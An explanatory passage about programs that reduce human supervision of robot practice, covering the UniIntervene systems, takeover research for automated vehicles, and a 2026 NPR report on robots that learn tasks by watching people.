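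Researchers have tried to reduce the load by giving part of the supervision to another program. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a model that predicts when a robot's practice has stopped making progress, then steers the robot towards a promising situation from an earlier intervention. On real manipulation tasks, it raised the success rate and substantially reduced human interventions. The results suggested that most of the work of supervising practice came from slow, unproductive attempts rather than serious failures. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the program decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, but a person can still take over if needed.

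Fewer interventions do not necessarily make supervision less tiring, because somebody may still have to watch. Transport researchers study a related problem, in which a person must suddenly take over from an automated vehicle, and try to improve both the timing of the takeover and the person's readiness for it. A program that learns from one person's interventions may also miss whatever that person missed.

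Some robots need even less from a teacher. *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (Riddle, 2026), an NPR report from April, describes what scientists called a key breakthrough towards robots that can figure out complex tasks on their own. Experts questioned how risky it is to let robots take charge of their own learning. In systems such as RECAP, the robot practises alone much of the time, but people choose the tasks and mark the attempts. If a robot chose its own exercises, its owner would have to find out what it had learned before correcting it.
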